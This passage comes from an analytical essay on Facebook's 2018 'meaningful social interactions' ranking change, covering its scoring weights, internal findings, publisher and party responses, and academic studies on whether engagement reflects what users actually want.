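| | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 210 |
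| Dispute | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 15 × 30 = 450 | 570 |

The dispute scores almost three times as much as the announcement, although it drew only 55 responses to the announcement's 112. Setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero lowers the dispute's total only to 470, because most of its points come from comments, and the formula does not measure whether they are hostile.

The stranger multiplier can make a much bigger difference. If all the activity on the dispute came from strangers, its score would be 570 × 0.3 = 171, below the announcement's 210. If strangers wrote only the comments and friends left the likes and reactions, the score would be 20 + 100 + 135 = 255, still higher than the announcement's. Strangers would have to account for about 90% of the dispute's points before the multiplier for it to rank below the announcement. The multiplier therefore lowers the scores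 of disputes among strangers on the pages of celebrities and newspapers, but not those of disputes between relatives.

Facebook used these totals of past interactions to judge whether a change to the feed had worked. To order the posts in one person's feed, it had to predict interactions, but a system built to raise the total will still favour posts like the second one.

### What Facebook found after the launch

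MSI achieved much of its purpose by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the effects of favouring comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

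Accounts conflict on whether users spent less time on Facebook after the switch. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Metz describes a November 2019 research note that reviewed 2018 and found MSI "beneficial for most metrics", with gains in daily users, revenue and the time users spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be right. Time on Facebook includes watching video outside the News Feed, so it can fall while time in the feed rises, and the August tests may not match a review of the whole year. Neither article gives the size of the change in time spent.

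Zuckerberg announced in early 2018 that Facebook had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. Readers could easily take this better-known figure as an effect of MSI, but the changes behind it came before MSI launched. His full statement, which Business Insider printed, attributes the reduction to changes made in the last quarter of 2017, mainly showing fewer viral videos.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how many. Still, the company had a warning from a measure other than engagement within about half a year of launch. The surveys came at roughly the same time as the tests showing more daily users, which casts some doubt on the argument that people who keep returning must be getting something they value.

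MSI also worked badly in some countries. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for what they called a more balanced strategy, which combined MSI with "appropriate amounts of video". One possible reason for the differences between countries, Zuckerman told CNN, is that people in Myanmar treat Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. In early 2019, about a year after the switch, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions (the number of times people open the app), which was one of the company's goals, and that better ranking of public content would work better. MSI had been meant to displace recommended video and public content, the remedies now under discussion.

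### Points for other people's comments

A post could also earn a place in someone's feed because of what other people might do with it later. Downstream MSI raised a post's rank if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In simplified form,

score = value of the viewer's own likely interactions + (chance that the viewer reshares × interactions expected further along the chain).

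A hypothetical example shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment from the viewer, so it scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A political video has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.18 and ranks below the photograph. But if there is also a 1% chance that the viewer will reshare the video, and a reshare would bring two significant comments from the viewer's friends, worth 60 points, that adds 0.6. The video then ranks first with 0.78, even though the viewer is less likely to like or comment on it, because of the comments it may prompt among their friends. The usual defence of engagement ranking is that it gives each person what they want, but that doesn't justify choosing what one person sees by how other people may respond.

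Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were far more common in reshared posts. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them. He also mentioned that publishers and political operatives said the 2018 change had led them to rely more on negativity.

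In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The test results are stronger evidence than the researchers' finding about reshares in general, because they come from changing the ranking and observing the effect.

A limit that covers only two categories depends on software that can recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, notes that the classifier for civic content had poor coverage in many of the countries the company considered at risk of violence. The team therefore planned to test removing downstream share MSI for all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would compare this with slowing down posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next, and with demoting "deep reshares",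 meaning posts at least two reshares away from the original. Each method would apply to 1% of users for a month, with another 1% as a control group. The team preferred such measures partly because they changed how posts spread without requiring Facebook to judge individual posts. The announcement gives no results, though one employee reported in the comments that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

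Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal for a wider change. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She wrote that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was hard to meet. Facebook used downstream MSI in the ranking because it was expected to produce comments and reshares, which MSI counts. Removing it would therefore probably lower MSI, even if every lost interaction had been somebody passing on a false story. A company can reasonably refuse to give up a lot of conversation between friends for a small reduction in misinformation. But to know whether it faced that tradeoff, Facebook needed a measure that distinguished lost conversation from lost misinformation, and by Stepanov's account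 it based the decision on MSI, which did not. Her memo is a second-hand report of what Zuckerberg said, but Facebook did not make the wider change at the time.

### The angry reaction

In 2017, before MSI, Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger response. An employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

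Reactions also varied in meaning. In December 2019, when all reactions still had equal weight, an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar found a "haha" insulting on a post that was not meant to be funny. Facebook revised the formula in early 2020 and again later that year, and at some point reduced the angry reaction to 1.5 points. In September 2020 staff announced that the angry reaction's weight would fall to zero around October 1. Deleted comments and single-character comments would also stop counting.

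Facebook chose a weight of zero for angry reactions partly for appearances. In a July document on the proposal, staff wrote that they had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Considering how a decision will look is not improper, but it is unrelated to how much Facebook can learn about a post from an angry reaction.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. In its summary, Nieman Lab attributes all of this to the cut. But Facebook planned to change other weights at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

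Reason (2021) objected that critics had ignored the other emojis. "Love" carried the same weight as "angry", and people used it about 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". Across Facebook as a whole, the extra weight on reactions therefore rewarded affection far more than anger. This is a fair correction to the idea that the company had simply set out to promote anger, but it doesn't answer the data scientists' finding, which was about the particular posts where angry reactions were concentrated. The rarity of the "angry" reaction may also help explain why removing its weight reduced activity on Facebook so little.

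Facebook also used classifiers to find bad posts and lower their scores, but some scores were too high for this to work. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving such a score would leave 500 million, still enough to put the post at the top of the feed. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that demotions of civic content were not working.

### The retreat on politics, and Facebook's defence

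In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. User surveys had prompted a broader effort to show less politics, after criticism of how people had used Facebook to organise protests before the riot at the US Capitol that January. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive categories such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. He was accepting, for politics, an argument that the company's researchers had been making more generally since 2019. By then, publishers and political parties had also complained to Facebook that the 2018 change rewarded negative posts.

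Backstrom did not think this discredited the approach as a whole. He said that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and reduce such exploitation. The documents partly support him, since the team did find problems and win changes, but they also show that its proposals could fail if they lowered MSI. Andy Stone, a spokesman, responded to a broader charge by denying that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Almost all arguments against MSI are compatible with both of his statements.

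Zuckerberg published a reply suggesting that the documents were selected to mislead, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Selection is a problem for judging whether MSI did more harm than good, because people whose job is to find harm will mostly write memos about harm. It matters less for the weights, the surveys, the 2020 changes and the effects of dropping the angry reaction. Facebook's spokespeople commented on several of these and, in the replies that the journalists printed, did not dispute the figures.

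A few months earlier, senators had asked Facebook in writing whether it had experimented with metrics not based on engagement, and why it had stopped. Facebook (2021) replied that its evaluation of employees was holistic and "does not turn on any single goal or metric". That may well be an accurate description of how the company assessed its staff, but it did not answer the senators' question about what Facebook had tried in the product.

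### What Meta says it optimises now

Meta no longer describes Facebook's feed in terms of meaningful social interactions. The phrase does not appear in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public explanation that Meta updated in June 2026. Meta writes there that the system orders posts from friends, groups and followed Pages by predicting what a user "will find most valuable and relevant". It also writes that the models that make these predictions help select the content a user is most likely to engage with.

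The page lists ten of the significant predictions. Four estimate whether the user will scroll past or skip something. Others cover opening a post in full screen, looking at the list of people who reacted to it, and following a link and staying on the website. Two estimate how strongly the user intends to interact with people they are connected to, which is the closest the list comes to the 2018 goal. Only one estimates whether the user would make an explicit request about the feed, by pressing "Show more" if Facebook offered the button. None predicts a survey answer, although Facebook said in 2021 that it used surveys, and Meta doesn't present the list as complete. The company publishes no weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a comment still counts as much as 30 likes.

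The Feed page covers only accounts that a user has chosen to connect with. Meta explains that a separate system adds suggested posts, reels and live video, including content from Pages and groups the user may not follow. In March 2026 Meta's engineers described "friend bubbles", which show on recommended reels that a friend has interacted with them. According to the summary in sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Friend Bubbles* (2026), the ranking predicts P(video engagement | bubble impression), the probability that a user will engage with a video after seeing such a bubble. Adjustable weights balance this against overall engagement with video. The engineers observe that content from friends often matters because of the strength of the relationship, much as the 69,000 people had told Facebook in 2017. The system uses the strength of a friendship to help predict whether someone will watch a video.

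## How publishers and political parties responded to the 2018 change

A ranking formula affects both which existing posts appear in a feed and which posts people write. A/B tests tend to miss the second effect.

Suppose half of a political party's posts are negative. A new formula makes each negative post twice as likely to appear in a feed as a positive one, and the party responds by making 80% of its posts negative. The table shows what percentage of the party's posts that users see are negative.

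| | Before the party adapts | After the party adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 50% | 80% |
| New formula | 67% | 89% |

In total, the new formula has raised the negative share by 39 percentage points, from 50% to 89%. An A/B test would measure an effect of 17 points if it were run before the party adapts, but only 9 if it were run afterwards, because users still on the old formula would also see the party's new posts. Returning everyone to the old formula would leave the share at 80% until the party changed its posts back.

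Testing for this second effect requires data on what publishers and parties posted. It also requires a comparison with producers or platforms that the formula did not affect, because news and politics changed for many other reasons between 2017 and 2019.

### What publishers told Facebook

Facebook had told publishers that the new formula would favour news people shared and talked about a lot. Mosseri said in an interview that such news would get "some sort of tailwind" (quoted in *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026).

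Many publishers lost traffic. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore showing that, in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local community forums. Other factors may also have affected these figures, though Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been its major source of traffic. More than a dozen publishing executives said that the change, after years of shifting policies, finally convinced them that they could not rely on Facebook for readers.

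In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. If all 16,000 comments met Facebook's definition of "significant", they would have earned as many MSI points as 480,000 likes from people with the same relationships to each other.

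Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He saw the same pattern with junk science, extremely disturbing news and gross images, so his complaint covered anything that provoked a reaction, political or not.

BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook's distribution and was losing traffic, so Peretti had an interest in getting the formula changed. It was also easier for him to blame the formula for his videos' poor performance than to consider whether people had tired of them. But he cited one of BuzzFeed's own successes as an example of the problem, and Facebook could check the numbers. His email is decent evidence that a large publisher felt the incentive, but it doesn't establish how far BuzzFeed changed what it published.

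Metz describes a memo from that November, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", in which a Facebook researcher examined the incentive more systematically. The researcher found that when posts linking to BuzzFeed drew more negative comments, more people clicked on the links. An analysis of 13 other popular publishers showed that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher warned that while some publishers would do the right thing, others would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

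This was only an association, and a shocking event would attract both clicks and angry comments under any formula. Metz also does not report a comparison with 2017, which would be needed to tell whether the 2018 change strengthened the link. But whatever the cause, an editor who saw that the stories with furious comments also brought in the most readers would have a reason to commission more of them.

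### What political parties told Facebook

The most specific claim that a producer changed what it posted comes from a Polish political party. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on what political parties had told the company. The Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm".

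Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid these attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Several European parties said engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. This may be the most serious claim in the documents, because a party's policies affect people who have never used Facebook. The published accounts do not name the parties or the policies.

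The Polish figure is an estimate by the party's own staff. A party that has turned negative has an incentive to blame an algorithm instead of its own judgement. Poland also had other reasons for negative campaigning, with local elections in October 2018 and European elections weeks after the researchers wrote their report. In Spain, the data firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political issues increased by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, before Facebook changed the formula, so the increase may well have been due more to the conflict in Catalonia than to the new formula.

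The agreement between parties in different countries is some evidence for their explanation. Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media in Central and Eastern Europe at the Woodrow Wilson Center, independently heard from many parties there that it had become harder to reach supporters through their Facebook pages. She thought this gave them an incentive to seek comments and shares, often by provoking anger. But all these parties could read Facebook's public explanation of the change, so they could have reached the same conclusion without each having good evidence for it. Coding a sample of each party's posts from before and after January 2018 would test whether the posts had become more negative. To attribute any shift to Facebook, researchers would also need to examine the same parties' speeches, leaflets and other messages outside the platform.

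### What Pages published

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, examined what Facebook Pages and groups published, but not its tone. They recruited 1,115 American users who agreed to share lists of the public pages and groups they followed. They collected 193 million posts, published between 2012 and July 2023, from a random tenth of the 251,220 entries on those lists, and used a language model to classify the English and Spanish posts as political or not. For each major ranking change, they fitted a statistical model to the period before it and projected what would have happened without the change.

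In the first year after the January 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. These are relative increases, so a share of 18%, the average over the whole period, would become about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts differed from the projection by less than 1%, so the share was higher because there were fewer posts about everything else than projected. If the projected share were 18%, non-political posts would have been about 16% below their projection in the first year.

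Zaman and colleagues describe this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data include every post that the sampled pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so a change in ranking could not have removed posts from the data. A more natural reading is that non-political pages published less than expected, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their posts. If so, some producers responded by giving up on Facebook, which would fit the publishing executives' accounts of losing faith in it. Feeds could then have become more political even if no political page had changed anything.

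The finding is compatible with the Polish party's estimate, because a party that replaces positive posts with attacks still publishes the same number of political posts.

The study has no comparison group apart from the projection, and the four years after the change included two national elections and a pandemic. By the same method, a ranking change Facebook made in June 2016 appears to have increased political posts by 4.2%. The year after that change included Donald Trump's election, which seems a more likely cause. The lists show what participants followed when they took part, which may differ from what they followed in 2018. Zaman and colleagues ask readers to treat their estimates as evidence of the effects' direction, not their exact size.

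### Which posts drew engagement

The social media tracking company NewsWhip reported in March 2019 that engagement with stories on Facebook in the first few months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) summarises the report. Stories on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns did well. "Angry" was the top reaction to political content, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

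The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in the Waco area of Texas. Its headline included the words "In Our Area", so people across the country probably took it for local news. The example shows how a publisher's small choice can produce a huge number of shares. But NewsWhip had no comparison group, and Nieman Lab acknowledges the same stories might have risen without a boost from the algorithm.

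A comparison between Facebook and Twitter gives somewhat stronger evidence. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah studied comments, shares and reactions on the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (2022). Near the end of 2018, posts by the Republican parties began to get far more engagement than posts by the Democratic parties. From January to June 2019, people shared the Republican posts 1,684,586 times, twice as often as the Democratic ones, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The number of posts does not explain the difference, because the Democratic parties were posting more often.

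The researchers dated the shift with a changepoint model, which estimates when the pattern in a series of numbers changes, so they couldn't choose a date to suit their explanation. They found no similar shift on Twitter, which is evidence against a general surge in Republican enthusiasm online. Something else that happened only on Facebook could still explain the shift, such as Republican supporters becoming more active there.

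The timing alone does not establish that Facebook's change caused the rise in engagement with Republican parties' posts. Facebook announced the change in January 2018, but the rise came in the fall, close to the midterm elections. The delay would make sense if the parties were slowly learning what worked, but it also leaves room for other causes, including later adjustments to the formula. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning wrote that without the algorithm itself "we cannot say what caused the change". It is also unclear from the rise in engagement whether the Republican parties had begun to write different posts.

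The result is also a reason for some caution about politicians' own accounts of how ranking affects them. In June 2018 the chair of the Republican National Committee, the House majority leader and Brad Parscale, who had run Trump's 2016 digital campaign, met Facebook executives to complain about the algorithm changes. Parscale believed that Facebook was using talk of a healthier platform as cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse since mid-2017, months before MSI existed. Within a few months of the meeting, local Republican pages were drawing far more engagement than local Democratic ones. Parscale may still have been right about the videos, since national campaign videos and local party posts are different things.

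*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,231 popular American news sites from 2017 to 2020. It used a dataset that Facebook released to researchers, with counts of views, clicks, comments and other actions for links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, then rose until early 2020. Links to other kinds of sites followed a similar pattern, so the turn in 2018 was not limited to news.

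The researchers also scored each news site's political leaning and compared the average site conservatives clicked on with the average site liberals clicked on. The gap widened moderately around the 2018 change, then gradually narrowed. The share of clicks on low-quality sites dropped suddenly in March 2018, then recovered. The drop occurred because one cluster of low-quality sites disappeared, so something besides a higher weight on comments was probably affecting the figures at the time.

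Events in 2020 make a simple explanation harder. Facebook seems to have reduced the weight of reshares early that year. Engagement fell, but the political gap widened much more than in 2018, and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites rose again. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that cutting the weight of reshares made comments relatively more important, and that comments come disproportionately from strong partisans. This is possible, but they fitted the explanation to a result opposite to the expected one, and the pandemic and presidential election may also have affected that result. They conclude that their analysis cannot determine how much of either shift the algorithm caused.

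### Whether readers' politics changed

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of how strong partisans could come to dominate a ranking. In the model, people read news about a question that has a true answer, such as how effective a vaccine is. Their initial views form a bell curve around the truth. They mostly click on items that agree with them, and on items near the top of the list. After clicking, they may like or share an item if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, and the platform ranks items by popularity. The 2018 change corresponds to an increase in η.

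In the simplest version of the model, someone with an average view never likes or shares anything. Someone 1 SD from the average likes or shares 39% of the suitable items they click on, and someone 2 SD away likes or shares 86%. If η is 10, a click on a suitable item by the average person adds 1 to its popularity, while a click by the person 1 SD away adds 4.9 on average and a click by the person 2 SD away adds 9.6. Per click, the person 2 SD away therefore has almost ten times as much influence as the average person over what everyone else sees.

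Raising η therefore increases engagement, but also moves the items people click on further from the truth and widens the gap between the two sides. This result assumes that people with extreme views are more likely to react. If everyone were equally likely to like or share, a higher η could help accurate information rise, as may happen with restaurant reviews. Fraxanet and colleagues' data support the assumption for comments, likes and angry reactions, which strong partisans on both sides gave more often per view than people in the centre. The support is weakest for shares. Germano and Gómez worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

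In the model, the supply of news is fixed, so a formula could make a feed more extreme without any publisher adapting. If publishers did adapt, the model would presumably understate the effect.

Germano and colleagues tested the prediction with 26,558 interviews from political surveys conducted in Italy by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. They measured how views changed after January 2018 among people who used the internet to form political opinions, then subtracted the change among people who did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

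Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves further from the political centre than centre-left or centre-right. Afterwards, that share rose 4.6 percentage points more among internet users than among others (about 0.1 SD) in the analysis with the most controls. In a smaller set of 14,837 interviews, the researchers also measured affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. It rose 0.067 points more among internet users, on a scale with an SD of 0.57. The article's text describes this as about 0.9 SD, but the figures in its own table give a small effect of about 0.12 SD.

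Of the outside studies, this one comes closest to isolating the 2018 change, because it compares two groups over a single year around the launch. The two groups followed similar trends beforehand, and the difference in their political positions became statistically significant from the third month, which is consistent with a gradual effect. But the surveys did not ask about Facebook, so the study relies on internet use, which is a rough substitute even though Facebook reached almost 80% of Italian internet users.

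The larger problem is that Italy held a general election on March 4, 2018. If the campaign had a different effect on people who followed politics online than on others, the method would attribute the difference to Facebook. Germano and colleagues find slightly larger estimates when they leave out January to March, which deals with the campaign but not with the election result or the months of coalition talks that followed. The analysis also compares groups at different times instead of following individuals, so some of the increase could come from people with strong views starting to follow politics online.

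A second test used US surveys by the Pew Research Center that asked people which social media they used. Germano and colleagues report that Facebook users became more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with users of other social media. This comparison fits the question better, but it relies on only six surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, three before the change and three after. Facebook's users could have changed in many other ways over that time.

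None of these studies fully separates the effects of the 2018 change from those of other events at the time. Researchers might get a better comparison by looking at how parties and publishers changed their posts in the 11 countries where Facebook combined MSI with more video and in similar countries where it relied more heavily on MSI. Facebook did not choose the 11 countries at random, but the comparison would remove the influence of anything that happened everywhere at once. Outsiders would need little more from Facebook than the names of the countries and the dates of the changes.

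## Whether engagement shows what users want

The parties and publishers that complained to Facebook about negative posts agreed that people responded to them. A defender of engagement ranking could reply that if people comment on such posts and share them, they want them, whatever the parties think. That reply relies on the first premise in the case for engagement.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest sitting next to a bowl of potato chips quickly eats nearly all of them, while hoping somebody will move the bowl out of reach. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how fast the bowl empties.

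### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model of somebody scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave.

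Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

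A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − W from each post, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

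Moreishness raises the number of posts viewed but lowers the value of the visit. If that value is negative, the user stays away and views nothing. Suppose a post is worth 3, the alternative is worth 1, and the reflective self wants two posts per visit on average.

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
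| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a platform changes its feed and the average visit grows from two posts to five. A five-post visit may be worth a lot to the user or very little, and its length doesn't show which. If the platform made the feed more moreish, meaning harder to stop scrolling, and keeps doing so, visits will grow longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with a value of zero.

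The platform in this model tries to make users as well off as possible and goes wrong only because it measures their wellbeing by the time they spend. Changing how platforms make money would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

The example also shows a limit to what a company can learn from retention. The user keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 4 to 1, because 1 is still better than nothing. This happens even though returning is entirely deliberate in the model, and one argument for retention was that opening an app again is closer to a deliberate choice than a click is. In a large population, some people would have better alternatives and quit earlier than others, so the company would see longer visits from fewer people, which would be a useful warning. The model assumes that people correctly predict how long they will stay. If they underestimated it, the warning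 would be weaker, because they might keep returning to a feed that left them worse off.

More moreishness can benefit users if the more moreish posts are also more valuable. If v is 3 + p instead of 3, for example, the value of a visit increases slightly until p reaches about 0.29, then declines. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when users aren't acting on impulse, such as when a platform recommends a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short video.

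A company could find out which feed it has by surveying people after their visits. In the very moreish feed, visits of two or three posts leave the user about 2.2 better off on average, while visits of ten posts leave them about 1.5 worse off. In the feed that is interesting for longer, a visit of ten posts is worth 20. So if satisfaction falls once visits pass a certain length, the feed is probably moreish. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, since in the very moreish feed three of the five posts are unwanted. Or it could insert a reminder to take a break, which gives the reflective self a chance to decide. If many people leave at the reminder, they were probably staying on impulse.

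Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, and their model can't confirm this. The model also doesn't measure how moreish any actual feed is.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one by asking users about the posts. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated these tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets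 like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated how partisan and how hostile it was, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows the average difference between the two feeds, with positive numbers meaning more in the engagement-based feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
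| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Among political tweets alone, the anger authors expressed differed by 0.75 SD. Readers felt happier with the engagement-based feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because Twitter tests its ranking for retention and contented people seem more likely to return.

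The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether engagement shows what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the engagement-based feed, but when asked, participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they preferred the chronological selection of political tweets. The engagement-based feed therefore presumably did better on non-political tweets. Engagement may be a reasonable guide to which football clips or recipes people want to see, but a poor guide to which political posts they want.

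The two feeds differ in which tweets they show as well as in their order, because the engagement-based feed can include accounts the user doesn't follow. The participants were paid online workers who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past most of them. Their ratings of authors' emotions and hostility could reflect their own politics, but Milli and colleagues got similar results when the language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets.

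Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preference, using the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed, and they made readers happier. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

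Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so ties between tweets were common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile, with no increase in the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

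This result complicates the idea that people are biased on impulse and fair-minded on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. For political parties, the pattern was reversed. People may see favoring their own race as a bias to overcome, but favoring their own party as a considered opinion.

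### Values people hold and posts they answer

Another kind of stated preference is what people say they value in life, rather than what they think of particular posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of each of 715 American users of X, recruited in September and October 2024, with the values expressed in posts. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes tradition, caring and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts.

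They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between people's values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly reflected their values. The correlation between their values and X's selection from those posts for the "For You" feed was −0.15, so X slightly favored posts that matched their values less. Because this analysis uses only followed accounts, it isolates the effect of X's selection better than the Twitter audit does.

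The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a second round of data collection, the Republican figure was slightly positive. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed conformity to rules, societal security and tradition over posts about caring and dependability. Users of both parties thought X's selection slightly matched their values, so they had mostly not noticed the mismatch.

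To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants did on X over the next 24 hours.

| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

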